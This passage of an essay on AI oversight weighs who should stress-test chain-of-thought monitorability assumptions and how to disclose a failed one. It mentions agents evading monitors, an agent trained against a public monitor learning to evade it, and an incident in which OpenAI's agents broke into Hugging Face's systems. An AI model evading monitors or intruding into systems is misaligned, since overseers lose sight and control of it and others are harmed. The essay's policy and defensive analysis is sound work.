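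These groups accept limits on what they can publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Under these terms, Apollo could probably announce that a clause had failed and say how much evidence was missing, but readers might not be able to check the finding.

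OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz is glad the pilot is happening but agrees that it doesn't meet the promise.

Outside testers also need to start early. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI hosting platform. It argues that testing only the final version of the model couldn't have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. A company may also use an agent internally for months before release, and the CoT assumption has to hold during that time too.

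### Prizes, forecasts and standards

Academic teams and prize contests are usually more independent than the other candidates, but have less access. They are well suited to the public series of artificial tasks. A prize would also give someone who finds a way past a monitor a reason to report it, which partly answers Wikström's worry that whoever breaks an assumption may keep quiet. But the organizer would have to run each submission, which takes far more work than multiplying two primes, and keep the winning methods private.

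Schulz uses prediction markets to track the assumption from outside. People in these markets trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. Schulz set up markets on technical milestones that affect his safety case, including whether the most advanced AI systems will still be reasoning models.

A company could use a prediction market on its own clause to decide when to retest early. But the market can't replace the test, because it can't pay out until someone establishes the result. Employees who already knew the result could also profit by trading on it.

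Standards bodies don't need access to models, because they would mainly settle what every company has to report. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends developing standards to measure monitorability and making it a key metric in decisions about development and deployment. The Forum is an industry body, so its support is encouraging, but it shouldn't write the standards alone.

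Governments have also begun to coordinate. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union, which completed its first guidance on evaluation in July. Standards take time to agree on, so they are better suited to setting the form of the assumption, such as requiring companies to state *ε* and *φ*, than to setting tasks that will soon be out of date.

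The table gives a rough comparison of the candidates.

| | Access to models | Independence | Skill | Funding | Secrecy of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Full | Low | High | Ample | Good against outsiders, but the same company trains the models |
| Government institutes | Depends on goodwill | High, unless fear of losing access affects them | High | Public money | Good |
| Independent evaluators | Negotiated | High, but lower if the company pays | High, but few people | Grants or contracts | Good |
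| Academic teams and prizes | Mostly public weights | High | Varies | Often small and temporary | Poor, except for generated tasks |
| Standards bodies | None needed | Mixed, since companies help write standards | Stronger on procedure than testing | Members or governments | Not needed |

### What current policy covers

Recent policy focuses on who should check AI companies. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the US administration's term for AI) is a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Under it, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, but it is not yet clear whether they will cover monitorability.

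Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined stronger legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside laboratories and let the government block risky training. The proposal doesn't list monitorability separately, but these evaluators could get the access that CoT tests need.

The US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) have also issued voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). NIST's AI centre is the closest US counterpart to AISI. One of the guidance's ten practices is to validate and secure monitors. This would help with legibility, but a company could validate its monitor without asking whether its agent needs a CoT.

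The UK has been more explicit about monitorability. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out a plan to develop best practice with companies. This could later inform formal standards, but AISI doesn't intend to make any of it mandatory. In December, AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defined monitorability as how well we can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended, and discussed how best practice could help.

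In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo expect CoT monitoring to become more important for public safety and national security as AI systems take on higher-stakes work.

In *Suspicious Minds*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability and that capability gains must not reduce our ability to scrutinize AI. Their concern suggests another use for the tests. After an incident, investigators will want to know what the agent was trying to do. If the company's legibility clause had already failed, they would have good reason to doubt an explanation based on the CoT.

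### Announcing a refutation

Publishing a refutation warns everyone who relies on the model, but it may also teach evasion. This risk is greater than in cryptography because a model may pick up the method in training, whereas an attacker has to find the research and apply it.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) had to make a similar decision about cryptography. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. In a public statement in December, they supported a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers and doesn't share these weaknesses. They left their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries out of the statement.

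A developer could do the same by warning users and withholding the method. But people who use the weak cryptography can switch to something better, while a company whose legibility clause fails may only be able to restrict its agent or rely more on other safeguards. Withholding the method also means the public can't check the finding the way it can check Weis's two primes.

Rumours can spread quickly when the public has few details. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) describes about ten days of alarm in late November over whether AI could break encryption. She points out that weakening a hardness assumption doesn't necessarily break a system that uses it.

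During this period, 21 cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) to advise researchers on disclosing advances like these. GeekRadar's *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group* (2026) found that by the morning of November 30 the group had published its members and remit but not its first statement. The group's page named no affected algorithm and recommended no action for users. *Is RSA broken?* was checking the page for updates every 15 minutes.

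The statement appeared later that day. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concerns separate results that Anthropic had shared with several members two weeks earlier. Anthropic had found a way for a quantum computer to solve certain sufficiently large lattice problems much faster than anyone had expected. Current lattice-based standards fix the relevant size at 256. At that size, the new attack needs far more computation than the old ones, and even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations wouldn't be nearly enough. The results therefore weakened the general assumption, but the attack was far from breaking the systems in use. CIRG advised people to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography and to choose the highest security level their application can support.

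An announcement about a CoT assumption should name the model, the clause and the parameters, give the number of runs and misses, and explain which safeguards users can no longer count on. The prompts, training data and records of successful evasion should go only to the few people who need them to repeat the test.

CIRG also asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. CoT testers should report the same things.

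### A possible division of labour

No candidate can do all six jobs well, but they could divide them as follows:

- Developers run short tests on every new version and give outsiders the access they need.
- Independent evaluators write the secret projects and run the full stress test inside the company.
- Government institutes keep a reserve set of tasks, maintain the reference monitor and repeat any test that seems to refute a clause.
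- Academic teams run the public series of artificial tasks.
- Standards bodies specify what each assumption and test report must contain.
- A panel like CIRG reviews the evidence and declares whether the clause has been refuted.

The developer should stop relying on a clause as soon as it fails a registered test, without waiting for the panel. If the panel later finds a fault in the test, the developer can start relying on the clause again.

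Developers would probably have to pay for much of this, preferably through a shared fund so that evaluators don't depend on the company they are testing. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part of the OpenAI pilot already looks a lot like contract work.

One objection is that developers could refuse to take part. Without a law like the one Amodei proposes, evaluators can do little more than publish a list of the models they weren't allowed to test. Customers could then treat the assumption as untested for those models.

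Secret tasks may also contain mistakes that outsiders can't find. This is a realistic concern, since METR had to correct its published catch rates and OpenAI found faults in its own consent test. Evaluators could publish each set of tasks once they stop using it. Outsiders would then find some of the mistakes, though possibly too late to affect decisions that relied on the tasks.

If a shared reference monitor's weights are public, a developer could train an agent against it, deliberately or not, and the agent might learn to evade that monitor in particular. The institute could reduce this risk by keeping the monitor's instructions secret and checking some runs with a second, undisclosed monitor. The company would still need to test the monitor it actually uses.

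The hardest objection to answer is that the process may be too slow. Apollo's assessment will take four months, and in the earlier example a result is valid for only six. If a developer replaces its agent every few months, outsiders will be able to test only some versions fully. The developer's short tests would then have to show which versions most urgently need a full test, so the arrangement would still depend heavily on the developer, which has the most to lose from a refutation.
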